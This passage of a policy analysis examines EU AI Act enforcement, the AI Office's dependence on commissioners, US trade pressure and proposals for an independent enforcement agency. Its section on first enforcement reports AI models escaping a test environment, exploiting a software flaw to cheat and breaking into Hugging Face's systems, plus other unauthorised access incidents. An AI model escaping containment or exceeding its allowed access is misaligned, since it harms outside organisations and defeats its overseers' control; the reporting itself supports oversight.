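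The Office therefore seems unlikely to have an implied duty of independence. It must still be impartial, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to treat people's affairs impartially and fairly, and the preamble confirms that the Charter binds the Office. A company could challenge a fine if officials had punished it to help a European competitor. But the Charter does not forbid a commissioner from telling officials how to handle a case.

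Even Austria's sentence, which would have applied Article 70 to the AI Office, would have done little to make the Office independent of the commissioners. Article 70 probably allows a ministry to supervise a national authority. But the sentence would have given companies and complainants a clearer argument against politically motivated instructions.

### Software for the police

The missing duty matters most where the AI Act would otherwise require complete independence. Suppose a company uses its own general-purpose model to build software that assesses the reliability of witness statements, and sells it to a police force. From December 2027 the high-risk rules apply to such software. A defence lawyer then notices that the software gives lower ratings to witnesses who make mistakes when speaking the national language.

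If police use software that a company has built on its own AI model, Article 74(8) would require the software's supervisor to meet the data protection standard of independence. But the new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for companies that build systems on their own models. The exception for policing covers AI systems "provided by law enforcement authorities". Read literally, it does not apply here because the company provides the software, so the company would be supervised by AI Office officials, who work under the commissioners' authority.

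| Who makes and uses the software | Who supervises the maker |
| --- | --- |
| The police build it on their own model for their own use | A completely independent national authority |
| A company builds it on another company's model and sells it to the police | A completely independent national authority |
| A company builds it on its own model and sells it to the police | The AI Office, on the literal reading |
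| A company builds it on its own model and sells it to Europol | The European Data Protection Supervisor, according to the preamble |

The comparison with Europol supports the literal reading. The preamble excludes systems that EU institutions place on the market, put into service or use, while the exception for national police mentions only systems that they provide. The legislators therefore seem to have known the difference between providing a system and using one. The amendment also requires a national authority to assist the Office when an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system, so the Office's work can evidently extend to software that governments use.

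The February comments also support this. Austria asked for an exception for every high-risk system under Article 74(8), and the Netherlands wanted to exclude whole areas, including law enforcement and migration. The legislators chose narrower wording. Austria also argued that a system for a single high-risk purpose could not count as a general-purpose system. But Article 75(1) covers any system "based on" a general-purpose model, and the amendment contains rules for high-risk systems under the Office's supervision.

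There are also reasons to doubt the literal reading. The legislators left Article 74(8) unchanged, and the preamble says national authorities should keep responsibility in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervision. It is also hard to see why witness software should need a less independent supervisor just because its maker trained the model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary of the amendment, describes the exception as covering systems "used for law enforcement". That wording would keep the company under national supervision, but it does not match the adopted text.

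The literal reading is probably correct, but the Court of Justice could decide otherwise. If the Office fined a company over police software, the company would have a good reason to ask the Court to rule, since it could argue that the Office had no power over the case.

The AI Office might be a better supervisor here than its legal status suggests. Article 74(8) is meant to prevent an interior minister from influencing checks on the minister's own police, and no national minister can give the AI Office orders. But the Commission proposes EU laws on police cooperation and migration and needs governments to support them, so it may not want to restrict a tool that several interior ministries consider essential.

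The police force would remain under the independent national authority. In Germany, the AI chamber would supervise the federal police, and it could check whether officers look at the statements or rely only on the ratings. Data protection authorities could also act if the police misused personal data. But if the fault lay in how the company built the software, the national authority would have to send its evidence to the AI Office and wait up to four months to learn whether the Office would act.

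## The AI Office's first enforcement and the pressure on the Commission

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had sent companies several rounds of questions but had not announced a fine or restricted a model. Over the summer, the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) considered the Office's response too weak. The US government had been threatening the EU over its digital rules for more than a year, which raises the question of whether the commissioners were holding the Office back.

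### The requests of 24 August

The Office titled its first formal demands "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

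The word "simple" probably comes from EU competition law, where a company may decline a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Euractiv reports that the AI Act obliges companies to answer, but that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company received no request because its safety work was good or because it talked to the Office often. Christoph had suggested in May that the Office could question every company that had signed the code of practice, which would have made such requests routine.

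The requests were a modest escalation. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, called the supervision before August very cooperative. The Commission had also announced in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it would continue its technical talks with companies after August and might intensify them.

### About 40 people for the most advanced models

Before August, Virkkunen told an MEP that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that over 40 of them, mostly with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people. In late September, the New York Times reported about 40, according to Uuk's summary. The differences may only reflect how each source counted,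 so they are not good evidence of cuts or growth.

The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though other units of the Office also work on the rules for models. Christoph adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act had more staff and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

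Understaffing can be a political choice. Despite the 2026 amendment's promise of adequate resources, a commissioner who wanted fewer cases could get them by leaving posts empty, without interfering in any investigation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, broke out of the environment where OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills, as Stan describes. To cheat on the test, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

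OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the AI Office. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is fair if OpenAI's report arrived after the blog post, but the public accounts do not show which came first.

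Another case shows the Office's dependence on companies more clearly. In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, but this became public only in September, when independent researchers revealed it. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had sent no official incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). This may not have been a breach, because the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without making clear how serious they must be. But if companies interpret the duty narrowly, the Office may hear about incidents months late or not at all.

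The Commission's questions became more specific in the autumn. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by their systems. Anthropic's case involved unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office acted because the two companies had voluntarily supplied documents that it found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

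*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had since asked both companies for more information. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

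This is slow for a problem that can recur within days, but not unusual for the Commission. The largest platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. An AI investigation opened in December 2026 would have taken about as long to start, with fewer staff. However, there is no public sign that the Office has tested any of the models involved or considered interim measures.

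Benifei and Axel Voss, the German MEP allied with the Commission's president, both criticised the response. Voss said that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology. Benifei thinks the Office's powers are sufficient. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes him calling on the Commission to give the Office "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". That suggests he sees the commissioners as part of the problem, although he gives no example of a commissioner blocking a case.

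Campaigners also want the Commission to go further. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two MEPs, sent EU leaders an open letter. They ask the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies report about themselves. That ability would have been useful in the RubyGems case.

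### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but these are planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face. A company could therefore argue that the exemption covers an escape from a closed test, even if the escape causes real damage.

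The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This makes sense for a law about systemic risk, since a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. He sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then.

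The Hugging Face case may be easier than others. If Sol was already available to European customers, OpenAI could hardly claim that the model was still in development. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the duty may not cover future ones. A hack by a model that no customer has used would be a much better test of the Commission's interpretation.

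Timing also makes a fine harder to justify. Model makers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, shortly after the July hack. OpenAI could object to a penalty for that single event. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that OpenAI's safeguards were still inadequate after 2 August.

These doubts may justify caution about fines, but they hardly justify delaying requests for information, since the Commission can make such requests to find out whether the exemption applies.

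### Pressure from Washington

The US government objected to the AI rules before the Office could enforce them. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to criticise the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

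The threats became more specific in December 2025. The US trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including the French model maker Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners from entering the United States. Because these bans targeted individuals, they could also worry officials who have no influence over trade policy.

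The Commission answers that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply to every company, whatever its nationality. Uuk reports that in autumn 2026 Virkkunen acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI rules but said the EU would keep enforcing its own.

American politics influences the Commission's diplomacy. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, hoping that a weaker Trump would make one more likely. Such calculations are normal for a body that negotiates with other governments, but they are a problem here because the same commissioners will decide whether to fine OpenAI.

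The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also needs the companies' cooperation. In September she announced that she would bring leading AI developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Her officials were then examining some of the same companies. A company that helps the initiative succeed might hope for milder treatment, and officials might expect the president to prefer such treatment too. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

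### Claims of company influence

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, say that large technology companies had too much influence on the code of practice. In 2025 they criticised special workshops where model makers could talk directly to the independent experts drafting the code. Most of the nearly 1,000 participants had fewer opportunities to do so. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance. It justified them by saying that the code was addressed mainly to model makers, and it promised the other participants minutes.

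The groups have a good case that access was unequal, but it is harder to show how much this changed the code. The final version requires companies to assess four risks in every case, including loss of control. It is less demanding on most risks to fundamental rights, which is closer to what companies wanted. But Meta refused to sign the code because it considered the text too strict.

The two groups made a similar complaint about the digital reform package that included the 2026 amendment. They compared the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers and found that many of the proposals matched the wishes of large technology companies. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson had ruled out any pause to the AI Act, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

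Lobbying may have influenced the amendment, but a match between the proposal and a lobbying paper does not prove that it did. The technical standards were late, as the Commission said. European companies such as Airbus and ASML had also asked for a pause, so the pressure did not come only from the US. The amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Office's powers over models, even though OpenAI and Google would probably have gained more from delaying those powers than from delaying the high-risk rules.

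### Fines despite the threats

The Commission kept fining American companies in 2025, which is the best evidence against the suspicion that it gives in to Washington. It fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the largest digital companies), X under the Digital Services Act, and Google under general competition law.

| Date | Company | Fine | Main reason |
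| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Apple | €500 million | It restricted how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere |
| April 2025 | Meta | €200 million | It made users pay or agree to the combination of their personal data for advertising |
| September 2025 | Google | €2.95 billion | It favoured its own advertising technology |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million | Its verification marks misled users, and it gave too little access to advertising and research data |

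The Commission fined Google five months after the White House called the fines on Apple and Meta economic extortion. Trump then threatened a trade investigation, but the Commission still fined X. These decisions show that the Commission does not always give way to such pressure.

But the Google case also shows how politics can enter a decision. The Commission had planned to announce the fine at the start of September 2025. The news service MLex reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected while the EU was waiting for the US to lower its tariffs on European cars. If the report is right, a commissioner delayed a competition case for trade reasons. The Commission still imposed a large fine a few days later, so the other commissioners evidently did not let trade policy decide the outcome.

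The size of the other fines is harder to interpret. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but the fines on Apple and Meta were far below 1%. The Commission may have wanted to limit the dispute with Washington, or it may have thought moderate fines were appropriate for the first cases under a new law. The list also leaves out any case that the Commission dropped or never opened because of pressure.

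Almost two years passed between the opening of the case against X and the fine. On a similar timetable, a first fine under the AI Act would come in late 2028. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can already say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another one.

### Politics, too few staff or a narrow law?

Four months of enforcement is too short a period to show that political pressure has weakened the AI Office. The Office asked few questions about the hacks at first, but a small team applying an untested law might have done the same under a fully independent head. However, political pressure, a small team and an untested law would each leave different evidence.

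| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Political pressure | Officials proposed stronger measures and commissioners or their advisers delayed them; cases stalled during trade talks; American companies got milder treatment than European ones for similar breaches |
| Too few staff | Cases stalled regardless of the company's nationality; the Office left complaints and reports unread; cases moved faster after it hired more people |
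| A narrow law | The Office acted quickly on released models but not on models in testing; the Commission's lawyers advised against action; companies won in court on the exemption for testing |

Much of this evidence is inside the Commission. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, can inspect Commission files, and the EU's Court of Auditors could review how the Office uses its staff. But if officials complied before anyone gave an order, neither body would find one. Interviews with former officials might then be more useful than documents, although people who leave on bad terms may exaggerate.

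The missing summaries of training data may be the best early test of the Commission's independence. A company that offers its model in the EU must publish a summary and cannot rely on the exemption for testing. An official can check in minutes whether the summary exists, although judging its quality takes longer. The Commission has already questioned companies on three continents about their summaries. If companies still publish no summaries and the Commission fines none of them, neither a narrow law nor a lack of technical staff would convincingly explain its inaction. If it acted against small European or Asian companies but spared large American ones, political pressure would be the most likely explanation.

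## Proposals to move AI enforcement to an independent EU agency

Commissioners make the final decisions in the AI Office's cases, so an obvious way to make enforcement more independent is to move those cases out of the Commission. Parliament proposed an independent AI Office in 2023, though without the power to fine model makers. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to correct shortcomings in enforcement. Since July 2025, researchers and policy advisers have proposed more detailed designs. Several started from the Digital Services Act (DSA), and not all of them suit AI.

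### Three alternatives for the Digital Services Act

In Verfassungsblog's *Independence as a Desideratum* (2025), Jan-Ole Harfst, Tobias Mast and Wolfgang Schulz argue that the Commission's political role can distort enforcement. The Commission might spare American platforms to avoid a dispute with Washington, or it might go too far. In 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, publicly warned Elon Musk about "harmful content" before Musk's livestreamed conversation with Donald Trump on X. It was unclear whether Breton was writing as a politician or as a regulator.

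The three researchers describe these alternatives:

- **Safeguards inside the Commission.** The existing team keeps its cases but gains legal protection from the commissioners, as the statistical office Eurostat and the anti-fraud office OLAF have.
- **A regulatory agency.** Parliament and the Council create a separate body by ordinary legislation and transfer the cases to it.
- **A new kind of EU body.** The legislators design an independent institution from scratch, with the European Central Bank as one possible inspiration.

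Safeguards inside the Commission would be the quickest option to introduce for AI enforcement. The Commission appoints Eurostat's director-general, for example, but the director-general must not take instructions on certain statistical work. Harfst, Mast and Schulz concede that commissioners could still apply pressure through hiring, dismissals and budgets. They add that Eurostat and the anti-fraud office OLAF have a basis in the EU treaties, which a platform enforcement team would lack. The AI Office would also lack a treaty basis.

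A bigger difference is probably that Eurostat and OLAF don't fine companies. Eurostat publishes figures, and OLAF investigates and makes recommendations. With OLAF's protections, the head of the AI Office could investigate a large developer without asking permission, but the College would still vote on the fine. The change would be more useful if the law also required the Office to publish its recommendation, because commissioners who rejected it would have to do so openly. The Commission could write some of these protections into its own 2024 decision on the AI Office, but it could also delete them later, so lasting protection would require an amendment to the AI Act.

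*EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, recommends separate Commission teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy, a weaker reform than an independent agency. Separate teams would change little if they answered to the same commissioner. CERRE's more ambitious idea would divide the Commission into a geopolitical executive, a regulatory authority and an internal market agency. That would probably require new treaties, since the present ones treat the Commission as a single institution.

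The European Central Bank's independence comes from the treaties, so every member state would have to ratify an amendment to give an AI regulator the same status. A body created by ordinary law would in effect be another agency, with the same legal limits as the others. The realistic choice for AI is therefore between safeguards inside the Commission and a regulatory agency.

### Bruegel's case for a separate watchdog

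In *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the economist Mario Mariniello makes an economic case for an agency. He argues that the Commission began as a technical body but now pursues climate, technology, trade and defence goals, and that such a political body cannot also be a credible watchdog because it can always exchange softer enforcement for something else it wants. Handing enforcement to an agency would remove that option and make the Commission harder to pressure. Game theorists call this "burning the bridge", by analogy with an army that is harder to frighten because it cannot retreat.

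A longer paper, Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), models this as a simple game. The EU decides whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US decides whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement is worth *B* to the EU and costs the US *L*. A tariff starts a trade war that costs the EU *D*(EU) and the US *D*(US). Bruegel assumes that *B* > *L* > 0 and *D*(EU) > *B*. The table uses the illustrative values *B* = 2, *L* = 1, *D*(EU) = 5 and *D*(US) = 3.

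| | The US imposes a tariff | The US imposes no tariff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The EU enforces | EU −3, US −4 | EU 2, US −1 |
| The EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, enforcement raises the EU's payoff by 2 whatever the US does, and a tariff always lowers the US's payoff by 3. The EU therefore enforces and the US imposes no tariff. If the US convincingly commits to answering every fine with a tariff, the EU gets −3 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it stops enforcing. If an agency makes the enforcement decisions and the Commission cannot stop it, the US gets −4 with a tariff and −1 without one, so it gains nothing from imposing the tariff.

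The model explains well why a threat works better against someone who can give in. However, its optimistic ending depends on the extra assumption that the US eventually gives up when an agency decides, because retaliation is expensive, even though the US is willing to accept that expense when the EU can give in. If neither side backs down, the result is a trade war, which is worse for the EU than not enforcing at all.

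Bruegel answers that the US could not keep up pointless retaliation for long. It mentions the British regulator Ofcom, whose investigation into X led the US State Department to threaten the United Kingdom in January 2026. The British government does not control Ofcom's investigations, so a regulator's independence evidently does not prevent threats. The US could also demand a change in the law instead of a milder fine, and the Commission would still be responsible for proposing changes.

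The game covers only weak enforcement, but Bruegel also worries that the Commission might enforce the rules too strictly in order to help European companies, because terms such as "systemic risk" are vague enough to allow it. Bruegel cites the Commission's language as a sign of growing protectionism. The phrase "protect European" appeared in Commission documents on the digital economy and related policies about four times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. The increase shows a change in rhetoric but does not establish that the Commission has made a biased decision.

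Bruegel's examples of weakness are similarly limited, because they concern policy choices that would stay with the Commission even if an agency handled the cases. The Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 and removed sovereignty requirements from a planned cloud certificate in 2024, both after American pressure. Bruegel studied three laws and, by March 2026, had found no evidence that the Commission had enforced them wrongly, though it noted that cases nobody opens are hard to detect.

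Research on other regulators gives the proposal moderate support. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries that found formally independent authorities had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Studies of utility and financial regulators tended to find that independence either helped or had no significant effect. Two studies of competition authorities found that the benefit disappears if independence exists only on paper. A legally independent AI agency with politically loyal leaders might therefore achieve little.

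### What the Meroni doctrine allows

Any agency would also have to respect the Court's 1958 judgment in Meroni (case 9/56). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court annulled it.

In paragraphs that Patrin (2021) reproduces, the Court held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court can strictly check their use against objective criteria. An institution may not delegate a "wide margin of discretion" that would allow the other body to make economic policy, because this would be "an actual transfer of responsibility".

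Checking whether an AI company has published a summary of its training data is close to a defined executive task, while deciding how much risk of cyberattacks on hospitals to tolerate is much closer to making policy.

#### The short-selling case

The Court of Justice of the European Union relaxed the doctrine in 2014, in case C-270/12. The case concerned short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. After the financial crisis, the EU let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict or ban the practice in an emergency, and the United Kingdom challenged this power in court. According to the Court's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013), Niilo Jääskinen wanted the power annulled because he thought it went beyond the harmonisation of national laws that Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European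 Union permits.

In its *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power because conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion. ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that had cross-border effects and that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. Repasi's *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2014) quotes the central finding that the powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". The Court also accepted that agencies can adopt measures that apply to everyone, according to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014).

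An AI agency therefore seems possible without new treaties, most likely under Article 114. But the short-selling judgment does not mean that legislators can simply copy the AI Office's powers into an agency's statute. ESMA's power had specific triggers, while the AI Act gives the Commission much more discretion by letting it restrict a model when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

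#### A more cautious judgment in 2024

CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) also relies on the Court's 2024 judgment in Banco Popular, which confirmed that agencies may exercise precisely defined powers. The judgment supports giving powers to agencies less strongly than CERRE suggests. The case concerned the forced sale of a failing Spanish bank under a plan that an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had drawn up and the Commission had approved. The Court held that the plan became binding only through the Commission's approval, because the plan involved wide discretion.

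The legislators could use the same arrangement for AI. An agency would investigate and draft the decision, and the Commission would have to approve it or object on policy grounds by a fixed deadline. This would be safer under Meroni but would leave the commissioners a veto. It would still be better than the present situation if the Commission had to publish its objections.

The doctrine creates a difficulty for supporters of an agency, because independence matters most when a regulator must make open-ended judgements about risk, and the power to make them is the hardest to delegate. The legislators could narrow the agency's discretion by setting specific tests and thresholds. But nobody yet has reliable thresholds for most dangers from advanced models, and any fixed in law could soon be out of date.

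### EU agencies that already fine companies

Bruegel bases its model on two financial agencies. ESMA supervises credit rating agencies directly, and the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU established in 2024, will supervise 40 large financial groups.

| | ESMA | AMLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides on fines | A board made up of the heads of national regulators | A chair and five full-time, independent members |
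| Who appoints the chair | The board selects candidates and Parliament must approve | The Commission lists candidates, Parliament examines them and the Council appoints |
| Grounds for removal | Serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions | The same |
| Who pays | Supervised companies cover part of the cost through fees | Supervised companies pay fees that depend on their size and risk |
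| Who reviews decisions | The Court of Justice, which can also change fines | The same |

ESMA and AMLA both have more formal independence than the AI Office on every point except judicial review, where the three are roughly equal. But they are imperfect precedents. For credit rating agencies, which ESMA supervises, EU law lists individual infringements, gives a range for each fine and caps the total at 20% of turnover, while the AI Act contains only a general cap and some criteria. AMLA has broader powers but will not be fully operational until about 2028. Its creation shows that the legislators consider such powers lawful, but it is not yet clear whether the Court will accept them.

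### Why Bruegel left out the AI Act

In September 2025 Bruegel wanted an agency to take over enforcement under the DSA, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the AI Act. In March 2026 it recommended one only for the DSA. It thought the DMA was too closely connected to competition law, which the Commission enforces under the treaties.

Bruegel's main reason against moving AI Act enforcement to an agency was that the rules were still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, which Parliament and the Council added after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments before the whole Act applied. Enforcers know where a law works badly, and if they moved to an agency, the Commission would have to draft further amendments without them. Bruegel also expected the DSA to face the greatest political pressure, because it affects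 what people can say online.

The concern about expertise is serious because the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. If some of them joined an agency and the rest stayed to write policy, both groups might be too small to do their jobs. Secondments could help, and the law could require the agency to advise on new legislation, as ESMA does on technical standards.

The concern about changing rules is less convincing. The 2026 amendment left the duties of model makers, which would be the core of an agency's work, largely unchanged. Bruegel also expects an agency to need three to four years to set up, so even one agreed in 2027 would probably not open before 2030. The concern therefore depends on how stable the rules will be by then. Changing rules can even be a reason to separate enforcement from the Commission, since the 2026 amendment began with the Commission proposing more powers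 for itself without an impact assessment.

Bruegel is not entirely consistent on the legal obstacles either. Its newsletter *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog?* (2026), from the same week, mentions "legal hurdles" to moving AI enforcement. According to the longer paper, the Meroni risk is lower for the AI Act because product rules leave little discretion. This is true of paperwork such as technical documentation, but a note in the paper says the duties on systemic risk may involve more discretion. Those duties are the main reason to want an independent enforcer.

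Since Bruegel wrote its paper, the 2026 amendment has brought together the supervision of very large platforms and that of their AI. An agency only for the DSA would also separate them. For ChatGPT, the agency would examine the risks of the search function, while the AI Office would examine the chatbot and the model behind it.

### Zenner and Koomen's plan: a forum first, then an agency

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) proposes including the AI Act and proceeding in three steps. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, one of the members of Parliament who have criticised the Commission's enforcement, but writes in a personal capacity. Maria Koomen is an independent analyst.

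The plan begins with a cooperation forum in 2027, modelled on one that four British regulators share. It would bring together existing EU bodies for data protection, platforms, AI, cybersecurity and other digital fields. The European Data Protection Supervisor would provide the secretariat, and the Commission would chair without a vote. The forum could exchange information and write joint guidance but could not decide cases. Zenner and Koomen admit that it would therefore leave the AI Office as dependent as before, but they see it as a cheap way to build trust.

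Under Zenner and Koomen's proposal, a Digital Enforcement Agency would follow during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. It would investigate and fine large platforms and makers of general-purpose AI models. In the long term, Zenner and Koomen want new treaties that would allow fully independent agencies for the whole digital market.

#### Would an executive agency be independent?

Zenner and Koomen would build their agency from the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU funding programmes. HaDEA would fail all four tests of independence in its present form. The Commission defines its tasks, appoints its director and steering committee, controls its resources and can require it to change its decisions. Moving AI cases to HaDEA without changing these arrangements would leave them under the same political control.

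Zenner and Koomen (2026) acknowledge in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* that an executive agency "isn't a regulator". Executive agencies also have no power to enforce rules against private companies. The full plan therefore requires a founding law under Article 114 to convert HaDEA into a different type of agency, as well as amendments to the AI Act and the other digital laws.

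This contradicts the plan's summary, which reads "No new EU agency, no standalone legislative proposal". Legally, the result would be a new agency with HaDEA's offices and accounting system. Converting HaDEA has practical advantages, since it already has premises in Brussels, where the Commission's experts live. But HaDEA's staff manage grants, so most of the investigators would have to come from elsewhere. Governments that oppose new EU bodies are also unlikely to overlook the founding law.

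#### How independent would the new agency be?

After the conversion, the agency would be much more independent than the AI Office. A chair and five full-time members would decide on fines, and a Commission representative would attend without a vote. The Commission would propose candidates for chair, Parliament would examine them and the Council would appoint one. Holders of political office and senior Commission officials could not apply. Members would serve five-year terms, renewable once, and could lose their posts only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions.

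The renewable term is a weakness, because the chair may want to please the Commission and the governments to get a second one.

The Commission would also keep the power to decide which models pose systemic risks. Zenner and Koomen want this for legal reasons, because designation involves discretion. But only the makers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. If a company persuaded the Commission that its model did not pose such risks, the agency could still check the model's documentation but not whether its safeguards against cyberattacks were good enough. The Commission could protect a company this way without interfering in any enforcement case. That would be harder if the Commission had to publish its decision with reasons and the agency could challenge it in court.

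The agency's money would come from protected lines in the EU budget and from fees. Zenner and Koomen would redirect the existing DSA fee, which cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income, and add fees where other laws have none. For AI, the fee would need a different basis, because developers can spend heavily before they make a profit, and a company with no net income would pay nothing. A fee based on turnover or computing power would be more reliable.

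The agency would need an estimated 450 to 500 staff. About 350 would come from Commission enforcement teams, including posts that are only planned. The estimate is based on AMLA, which expects to have slightly more than 400 people for 40 financial groups, or about ten for each. Zenner and Koomen allocate 140 people to general-purpose models and data, to cover 10 to 14 companies. The AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026, and covering that many at the same ratio would take over 300 people. The ratio is only a rough guide, since small developers presumably need less attention than large banks.

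### The designs compared

CERRE's 2026 paper proposes a similar agency with stronger links to national regulators. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which the agency would supervise, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE says the companies bear no responsibility for its contents.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Who would appoint | Who would pay | Legal change |
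| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards inside the Commission | A protected team would investigate, but the College would probably still decide on fines | The Commission | The EU budget | Possibly none, but an amendment to the AI Act for lasting protection |
| Bruegel's agency, for the DSA only | A small board like AMLA's | The Commission, Parliament and Council, as for AMLA | Probably platforms, through fees | An amendment to the DSA |
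| CERRE's agency, for the DSA, DMA and AI Act | A small executive board, with a second board of national regulators | Member states, with Parliament's approval | Not specified | New legislation but no treaty change |
| Zenner and Koomen's agency, for AI, platforms and data | A chair and five full-time members | The Commission, Parliament and Council | The EU budget and fees | A founding law and amendments to each digital law |

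### Objections to an agency

#### Lost expertise and delay

Harfst, Mast and Schulz warn that a transfer could disrupt current cases and lose experience. The danger is greater for AI because few officials know how to test advanced models, and some of them might join a company instead of moving to an agency. The EU has managed such transfers before, for example when it set up the European Chemicals Agency partly with experts from the Commission's research centre, who had to move to Finland.

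The delay in creating an agency is harder to avoid. If the legislators wait for the 2029 assessment, an agency is unlikely to open before the mid-2030s. The budget negotiations might bring this forward to the early 2030s. In the meantime, the AI Office would have to handle several more generations of models. Safeguards inside the Commission would therefore be worth having even if an agency is the final goal, although they could also become an excuse never to create one.

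#### Weaker political backing

A commissioner can defend a fine to a prime minister or an American trade official, and the Commission has other things to bargain with. An agency's chair has much less influence, which could matter if the agency wanted to withdraw from the market a model that thousands of European companies depend on.

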